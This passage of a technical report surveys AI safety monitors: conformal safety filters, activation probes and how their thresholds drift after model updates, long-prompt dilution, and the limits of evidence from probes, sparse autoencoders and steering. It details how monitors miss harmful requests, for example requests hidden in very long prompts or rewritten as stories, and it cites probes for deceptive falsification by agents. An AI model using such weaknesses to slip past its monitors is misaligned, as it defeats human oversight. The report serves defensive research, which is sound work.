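*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) gives an example of the second outcome. The task was to detect answers that contradicted a source document, using the cosine between the answer's embedding and the document's. A threshold calibrated to catch 95 percent of ChatGPT's false answers caught 94.5 percent of them, but it also flagged every correct answer, which made the embedding score useless at that threshold. A small language model asked to judge the same kind of answers flagged only 7 percent of the correct ones, though it caught just 67 percent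 of the false ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 598 hazards and δ = 2 percent, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score. If the hazards are independent, about 35 percent of such calibration sets give a threshold with a true miss rate above 2 percent. The limit applies to each hazard separately, so a robot that meets 50 independent hazards, each with a 2 percent chance of acceptance, has a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one.

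### The price in refused safe actions

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares how many safe actions a filter refuses when it uses different latents under the same conformal bound. According to the paper's theorem, the chance of accepting a hazard is at most δ if the encoder and the score are fixed before calibration and any new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration hazards. If the backup action also always keeps the robot in recoverable states, the chance that one step takes it out of them is also at most δ.

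The test used a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. Each action consists of five pushes, and the action counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall before it brakes to a stop. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8 percent of the actions were hazards.

The experiment compared three latents. The planner latent came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the jointly trained latent came from the same type of model with the labels added to its training. The safety latent came from a separate encoder trained only on the labels, and it has 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two. The filter for each latent used the same kind of small neural classifier as its score. The table gives percentages at δ = 2 percent, averaged over 200 random choices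 of calibration hazards.

| Latent | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.8 | 15.3 | 30.2 |
| Jointly trained | 2.1 | 11.6 | 31.8 |
| Safety | 2.1 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

All three accepted about 2 percent of hazards, as the theorem predicts, but the safety latent roughly halved the number of refused safe actions. The percentage of safe actions refused varied with the calibration hazards, and the middle 80 percent of results ranged from 26 to 34 percent for the planner latent and from 14 to 18 percent for the safety latent.

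With the planner latent, the filter also accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused, more than seven times the permitted rate. The theorem allows this because it limits only the average miss rate over all hazards, most of which involved walls. An operator who needs a limit for one type of hazard has to calibrate on that type separately.

### Why overlap forces refusals

Suppose a representation gives the filter the same input for every hazard and for 40 percent of safe actions. A filter that accepts no hazards must refuse all of those safe actions too. If it accepts 2 percent of hazards at random, it also accepts 2 percent of the safe actions that look identical, so it still refuses 39.2 percent of all safe actions. A larger classifier or a different distance measure can't reduce this, because the inputs are identical.

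Real latents are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and actions into cells. They defined overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of safe actions. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the planner latent and 44 to 46 percent for the safety latent.

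Some filters can go below these figures. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, and a calibrated one may accept a few hazards, which is why the filter on the planner latent could refuse only 30.2 percent. Overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of latent groups from 100 to 200 lowered the overlap to between 84 and 86 percent for the planner latent and to 37 percent for the safety latent.

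A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The two planner latents in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as latents from different pairs. The filter on the planner latents made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The filter on the safety latent made the correct decision for both scenes in 86 percent of pairs. Both encoders received images in which the block was visible, but the world model's training had left almost no information about it in the planner latent.

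The classifier causes some of the refusals of safe actions, though. Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the simulator's full state, which includes the position of the block. That state and the action determine the outcome, so a perfect classifier would refuse no safe actions. The table shows the percentage of safe actions that each filter refused at different permitted miss rates.

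| Permitted miss rate | Planner latent | Safety latent | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.8 | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 20.5 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 30.2 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

At a permitted miss rate of 2 percent, the filter given the full state still refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, only slightly fewer than the filter on the planner latent. The safety latent can't contain more information about the outcome than the full state, so its advantage must come from encoding that information in a form the classifier can use more easily. The advantage disappears at 20 percent, where the filters can accept the hazards that are hardest to distinguish.

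When the planner controlled the ball without a filter, the ball reached 72 percent of reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended with it hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. The filter on the planner latent cut wall collisions to 1 percent and block collisions to 3 percent, but the ball reached only 39 percent of reachable goals because the filter's refusals often stopped it permanently. With the filter on the safety latent, the ball again reached 72 percent of reachable goals, with wall collisions at 6 percent and block collisions at 1 percent.

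The theorem doesn't cover this last experiment, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, while the experiment uses actions chosen by a planner. Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests on other world models and real robots.

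## Thresholds, false alarms and drift

A probe that separates harmful from harmless activation vectors well can still make a poor monitor, because its error rates at a given threshold hold only while new scores resemble the ones used to choose that threshold. AUROC can stay high even after the scores shift.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful inputs have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of harmless inputs and 75 percent of harmful ones. The developer then updates the model, and every score s becomes 0.5 + 1.2s. The update preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But the old threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so it flags 6.4 percent of harmless inputs.

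The table gives the rates, in percent, at the old threshold after different changes to the scores. AUROC is 0.983 in every row.

| New score | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| s (no change) | 1.0 | 75 |
| s + 0.5 | 3.4 | 88 |
| 0.5 + 1.2s | 6.4 | 93 |
| −0.5 + 0.8s | 0.02 | 30 |

The change in the last row is the hardest to notice because false alarms would almost disappear, and an operator might mistake that for an improvement.

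If harmless activation vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, a linear probe with weights w and bias b gives them scores with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ + b and variance wᵀΣw. An update changes the false-positive rate if it moves the average harmless vector along w or changes the vectors' spread along w. AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores relative to their spread, so shifting both groups' scores by the same amount does not change it.

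### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deceptive behaviour on records of a Gemini model working as an agent. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold meant to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent.

If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply detection rates of about 79 and 71 percent at those settings. The comparison is rough, since the study counts false alarms per turn and detections per run. Still, the gap suggests that a few neutral turns scored unusually high, as six harmless cases did in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.94. Shifting or rescaling all the scores can't fix that. The developer would have to find out what those turns have in common and add similar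 ones to the training data.

Small differences in AUROC can also accompany large differences in detection rate. Sim and Park found that combining layers raised the average AUROC by only 0.014 over the best single-layer probe, but at a false-positive rate of 3 percent it raised the share of unsafe prompts caught by 7.9 percentage points.

### When harm is rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful requests and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct.

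In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The calibration method described at the start of the report needs 59 independent harmless cases to certify a rate of 5 percent, but would need about 315,000 to certify this lower rate. Because the problem comes from the rarity of harm, it affects even a probe with well-chosen training data and a stable threshold.

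Developers can make each false alarm less disruptive instead of making false alarms rarer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A first-stage flag doesn't block the request, so developers can set a looser threshold there. If the second stage in the example also catches 95 percent of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests remain, and about one final alarm in 12 is correct. This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, but both might easily flag a harmless question about computer security.

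Probes suit the first stage because they need so little computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes added almost none and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

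### Replacing the model under a probe

An operator may keep the same probe and threshold when the developer releases a new version of the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how this affects error rates. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, testing two of the updates on two datasets.

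The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the comparisons. Its second column averages the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the Mistral figure is slightly higher than 15.12/1.01.

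| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, percent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | × 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, between two training stages | × 1.05 | 82.9 → 83.7 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
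| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the last row, the monitor lost half its detections while AUROC fell by only 0.004. In all ten comparisons where false alarms at least doubled, the monitor also caught more harmful prompts, as in the example where scores shifted upwards.

Eight of the ten large increases came from nine comparisons, most of which were updates from a base model to an instruction-following one. The other nine comparisons, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, included two large increases and the one large fall. But Shire and Kim used raw prompts in the first group and each instruct model's chat format in the second, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

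A looser threshold helped somewhat. With a target of 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the false-positive rate at least doubled in five comparisons and again fell by more than half in one. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks made little difference. In the first group, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of nine comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probes.

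### Shift and spread explain most of the change

Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores could account for these changes. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ their values after it. The researchers took every old score s, replaced it with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the results exceeded the old threshold.

They had registered this test before seeing any results from the second group of updates, which they examined at up to seven layers each. The calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 cases. Many of those cases had barely changed, so the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 are a harder test. The calculation succeeded in 17 of them, while a version that used only the change in mean succeeded in nine, so both the shift in mean and the change in spread matter.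 The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can't predict a change before the update.

An update can move the average vector for harmless inputs almost perpendicularly to the probe's direction and still change the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. They measured how far this average moved, with each coordinate scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Safety training moved it by about 51 at an angle of nearly 88 degrees to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), which shifted it by about 2.1 along the probe. General training moved it by about 29 with a cosine of −0.001, a shift of only about 0.04 in the opposite direction along the probe.

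The safety-trained model's false-positive rate reached 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times for the other model. A cosine of 0.041, though small, is more than three times the average size for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run, so their explanation is tentative.

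Overall similarity between the old and new vectors is also a poor guide to whether a probe's false-positive rate has changed. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, one common similarity measure, where 1 means the same geometry, was at least 0.993 in every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Two sets of vectors can match closely in most directions but differ along the one the probe uses.

### Resetting the threshold

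If the ranking is intact, the operator only needs a new threshold. In the first example, a threshold of 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.30 restores both original error rates. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first group and used the scores to reset the threshold. This required no new labels and brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

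Resetting the monitor didn't always restore its detection rate. After the Mistral update in the table's first row, the reset monitor caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6 percent before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the operator's current traffic.

A threshold that flags ten of 1,000 stored prompts gives a false-positive rate of about 1 percent on average, but chance alone can put the true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most 1 percent, an operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores and raise an alarm only above it. This calibration guarantee depends on the same conditions as the earlier one, and the higher threshold will catch fewer harmful prompts.

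### Updates that damage the ranking

Some updates also change how well the old direction separates the two groups. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them without retraining after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in about 43 percent of cases, and combining the two in 54 percent.

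How much fine-tuning degraded the probes depended on the property they detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8 percent for probes trained to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The personal-information probes degraded most when the fine-tuning concerned privacy.

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models regained most of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the models' representations, but the old probe's direction was no longer a good one for reading it. Unlike a shared shift in the scores, this geometric failure can't be repaired with a new threshold.

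A linear map from the new activation vectors back to the old ones can help, and fitting it requires only running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Judged by AUROC, such a map repaired all 111 damaged cases that Duan selected for repair. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their first group of updates, in which AUROC had barely changed. With the original threshold, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons with one kind of map and in six with the other. An operator who realigns the vectors therefore still needs to check the threshold.

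The two studies differ on how often fine-tuning damages the ranking. AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs and by 0.037 in Duan's. The studies used different models, datasets and amounts of training, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Duan's finding that quantisation is nearly harmless also concerns AUROC, so it doesn't show whether quantisation changes the false-positive rate at an old threshold.

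### A few harmful tokens among a million

A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same but the inputs become much longer. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe failed this way, because averaging dilutes a short cyberattack request in a very long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10 points above the others. They raise the average by 5 points in a 100-token prompt, but by only about 0.0006 points in a 900,000-token prompt.

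An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. If it gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens receive 95 percent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.1 percent in the long one. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88 percent of the long attacks.

Scoring a prompt by its highest token score avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If token scores were independent and standard normal, the median highest score would be about 2.5 among 100 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000. Real token scores are not independent, but the effect can still be large, as the table shows. The table's figures are percentages.

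| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Trained with attention, then using the highest token scores | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Kramár and colleagues selected the design in the last row for further tests. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average as the score. A short harmful passage can then raise the score however long the prompt is, and one unusual token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum over tokens. They trained the probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as short-prompt training.

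The plain average fails mostly because of its design, which can't give more weight to harmful tokens. The attention probe's training data contributed at least as much to its failure as its design did, since the same kind of probe worked well after training on long prompts.

The window design also had weaknesses that dilution doesn't explain. It missed 42 percent of short harmful requests that Gemini had rewritten as stories, a format absent from the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text directly, missed 21 percent of them, so part of the difficulty lies in the requests themselves. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that some labels in their data are wrong.

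To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and missed attacks 2.5 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. An operator who weighted these errors differently could choose another threshold and get a different monitor from the same probe.

### Many chances to raise an alarm

When an agent works on a task for hours, its monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of ten independent checks has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. To keep the rate for the whole task at 5 percent, each check would need a rate of about 0.5 percent. Gao points out that the rate per task can't be determined from AUROC over single checks, because it also depends on how many checks a task involves and how strongly their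 results are correlated.

In the experiment with planted instructions, Gao accounted for this by allowing ten attempts at each task and setting thresholds from the highest score among each task's safe attempts. The calibration set had 100 tasks, enough to certify a 10 percent limit on the share of tasks with false alarms, but the main activation probe flagged safe attempts in 14 of 75 test tasks, or 18.7 percent. If calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution, a result that high would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time. The two sets of tasks probably differed in ways that affected the probe's scores, since chance is an unlikely explanation and the thresholds already accounted for the number of attempts.

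Collecting more calibration tasks of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. In another test, with a web-browsing agent, the problem was too little data. Gao had only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, too few to certify a limit of either 5 or 10 percent, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms.

Training can also optimize the wrong part of the score distribution. For a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, Gao tried a training objective that counted only the ranking at false-alarm rates up to 10 percent. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold certified for a 10 percent false-alarm limit, detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, and a similar objective for a 5 percent limit made detection much worse, so the result shows only that AUROC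 and usefulness can move in opposite directions.

### One threshold on three kinds of traffic

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a larger probe for agents at Reflection AI. It is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a running state after each token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation without averaging over all of them.

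The researchers divided conversations into passages that each contained one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each passage as harmful or harmless, and they trained the probe on about a million of these labels. A version of the probe trained with one label per conversation was better at recognising conversations that contained harm, but worse at locating the harmful passage. The choice of labels therefore affected what the probe learned to detect, even with the same network.

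Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On test conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7 percent of the passages under the same 5 percent limit. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

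With the same model and thresholds, the probe's false-positive rate varied about tenfold between sources of harmless traffic. The probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 5.73 percent of 750 harmless security questions from a public benchmark. On that benchmark it caught 78.7 percent of harmful requests. The false-positive rates differed because of the content of the inputs, not because an update had moved the activation vectors. Security questions resemble the requests that the probe learned to flag. An operator therefore has to measure a threshold's false-positive rate on the traffic that the monitor will see.

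Even the lowest of these false-positive rates would produce mostly false alarms if the base rate of harm were low. If one coding session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught every one, a false-positive rate of 0.56 percent would mean that fewer than 2 percent of its alarms were correct.

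## What probe and dictionary results establish about a model

Error rates measure how often a monitor is wrong on one kind of traffic. Researchers often draw larger conclusions from the same probes and dictionaries, for example that a model represents harm, that it relies on this representation when it refuses a request, or that it contains no undiscovered dangerous feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and gives a geometric reason why evidence for each claim doesn't establish the next.

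| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why the claim above isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The activation vector carries information about a property | Some decoder beats a baseline that doesn't use the vector | |
| A stated class of decoder can read the property | A decoder of that class reaches a stated accuracy | Overlap or curvature can put the property beyond a linear probe |
| The feature's direction is known | The estimated direction matches the true one, apart from sign and length | Different directions can give equally good scores |
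| A substitute preserves behaviour | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the vector | A part with little variance can have a large effect |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour | Adding or removing it has the expected effect by the proposed route | A sum can be accurate even if its separate directions are wrong |
| The account predicts new behaviour | Correct predictions for changes that played no part in building the account | Directions overlap, so an effect may belong to a neighbouring feature |

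The six claims don't have to be established in a strict order. For example, researchers can show that pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour before they know which feature the direction corresponds to.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed linear probe doesn't show that a property is absent. In the modular-arithmetic networks described earlier, the output layer could decode answers that a linear probe could not. Interference, curved features and a shortage of labels can all cause such failures.

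*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token activation vector. The vector therefore determines the whole prompt and every property that depends only on the prompt's text, which makes the mere presence of such information in the vector almost trivial.

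The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and prompt length are finite and that every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has and ReLU lacks. It also assumes that training starts from parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors equal, and training preserves this because gradient steps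 can't map a region with volume into a set without any. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The theorem concerns only exact equality. It gives no minimum distance between the representations of two prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that a decoder could tell the prompts apart when there is noise. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, but the closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart, compared with 0.620 in the last layer.

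It also treats the parameters and activations as exact real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many activation vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than vectors at 16-bit precision, and some of those prompts must share a vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, and ordinary prompts may never collide in this way. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but found some after rounding to 4 bits.

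Even when activations determine the prompt, recovering it may be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact text of 20-token prompts from GPT-2's activation vectors, but their method needs the vector at every token position. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, rather than to whether an answer exists.

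Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. This is right for properties of the prompt's text, but it doesn't make a successful probe more informative about the model. Their theorem that a network's representations determine its prompt also covers networks with random parameters, so it applies equally to a network that has learned nothing.

Linear probes can even read some properties from untrained networks. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, in suitable random one-layer networks, a linear probe can detect when any two chosen input features are both active. They also describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which probes on an untrained chess network scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript. Anyone who claims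 that training produced a representation should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A claim that a property is absent from a model's representations is defensible only if it specifies the decoder, the data and the accuracy. For example, researchers might report that no linear probe trained on 2,000 labelled prompts had an AUROC above 0.55 at a given layer. They would also need to check that the same procedure can find a property of similar strength that they know is present.

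An inactive entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent a feature. For example, a dictionary might have one entry for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". If the two entries have perpendicular directions of length 1, rebuilding the vector for "short" activates both at 1, for a total of 2. If the direction for "short" instead already includes "begins with S", that entry alone rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Training often penalises total activation, so it favours the second arrangement, which leaves the "begins with S" entry inactive for "short" even though the word begins with S.

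Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE entry for words beginning with S did not respond to "short", and a separate entry for that word carried the first-letter information. A monitor built on an entry for harm could similarly miss a specific kind of harm, even if the entry looks accurate on the examples that activate it most.

### Which directions are the model's own?

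A dictionary can reconstruct activation vectors well from the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with synthetic vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. It activates the same number of entries for every vector. The data therefore contained enough information to find the directions, but the other three designs reached a different solution.

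When feature frequencies were very unequal, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them belonging to the most common features. This is bad for safety because a dangerous feature may be rare.

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained versions with one part restricted. One version kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values, and another fixed the encoder, which determines when each entry activates. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table compares the soft-frozen SAEs with the fully trained ones.

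| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activations from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from the single best entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than "close to random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02, so the soft-frozen entries could still learn to align with a direction far more closely than chance.

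The fully fixed directions are a cleaner test. They explained 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, well below full training. But when about 225 entries were active at a time, they matched full training at detecting a concept from one entry, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

Random directions also reconstruct a vector better when they are selected to match it. In 2,304 dimensions, 160 random directions picked in advance account for about 7 percent of a random vector's squared length. If we instead pick the 160 that best match the vector from a dictionary of 73,728, as an SAE can, the share rises to roughly 40 percent, even though the directions are still random and contain no information about the model.

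Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a final judgment against SAEs, and some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and colleagues in which a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 works out which person a sentence refers to. If a new SAE clearly beat the random baselines, there would be better evidence for its directions.

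Another check is to train the dictionary twice from different random starting points. Leask and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also review, found that 94 percent of the entries in one small dictionary had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Other training objectives gave different features on each run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries were mostly rare and responded to surface details of the text, but together covered a similar subspace each time.

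A subspace can be stable across dictionary training runs even if the directions found within it are not. For example, two runs could find different pairs of directions that span the same plane. An alarm tied to a single dictionary entry could then stop working after someone retrains the dictionary, while a probe fitted to the whole plane would still work.

A readable description of a direction doesn't establish that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction in the language model BERT. The participants found a pattern for 80 percent of BERT's own coordinates and 82 percent of random directions, but for only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. Whatever direction a researcher picks, the high-scoring sentences resemble one another because they lie in the same region of the space.

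### Substitutes that preserve behaviour

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether a reconstruction can replace the activation vector, because a small part of the vector can have most of the effect on the model's output. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues found the directions to which a model's output was most sensitive. The part of a concept's vector that lay along a few of these directions had only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 percent.

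Some substitutes match the model's output only because they include the part of its activations that the dictionary doesn't explain. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which maps how features influence one another, adds this reconstruction error back at every step so that its substitute gives exactly the model's output on a given prompt. In one 18-layer model, 39 percent of the traced influence, weighted by strength, ran through these error terms. Matching output therefore doesn't show that the named features are responsible for the behaviour.

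### Steering and removal

Successful steering along a direction does not prove that the model uses that direction, though researchers often take it as proof. Steering can also change a feature that the model reads along a different direction. Suppose later layers read a feature along a unit vector a, and a researcher steers along a different unit vector w whose cosine with a is c. Adding αw to the activation vector changes the reading by αc. Even if c is only 0.12, setting α to 50 changes the reading by 6.

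Removing w is a stricter test than adding it, because a researcher can make up for a poorly aligned direction by adding a larger multiple of w, but can't remove more than the vector's whole component along w. Removal replaces x with x − ⟨w, x⟩w. If x contains the feature with value t, the reading falls from t to t(1 − c²), so with c = 0.12, almost 99 percent of the signal survives.

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were necessary for those behaviours by removing them from models in four families. Most of the directions detected the behaviour on new examples with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along them changed how often it occurred. Removing them often gave a different result. In Gemma-2, removing the difference between the average vectors for the two classes raised the refusal rate by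 3 percentage points instead of lowering it.

The suspected cause was a companion feature such as formality or sentence length. To correct for it, the researcher removed the direction in which vectors varied most within each class and recomputed the difference between the class averages. Removing the corrected direction cut Gemma-2's refusals by 17 points. The cosine between the original and corrected directions was 0.54. If the model uses the corrected direction, removing the original would have left about 71 percent of the signal.

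In the resulting procedure, the operator uses the original direction if its cosine with the corrected direction is at least 0.80, and the corrected direction otherwise. The operator then removes the chosen direction at every token and checks whether the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. The chosen direction passed this check in 17 of 22 cases, and the procedure raised an alarm in the other five.

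The researcher set the 0.80 cut-off using the same 22 cases, so the result doesn't measure success on new data, although any cut-off from 0.55 to 0.92 would have given the same choices. The five alarms don't rule out a direction that would have worked, because the procedure considers only two candidates per case.

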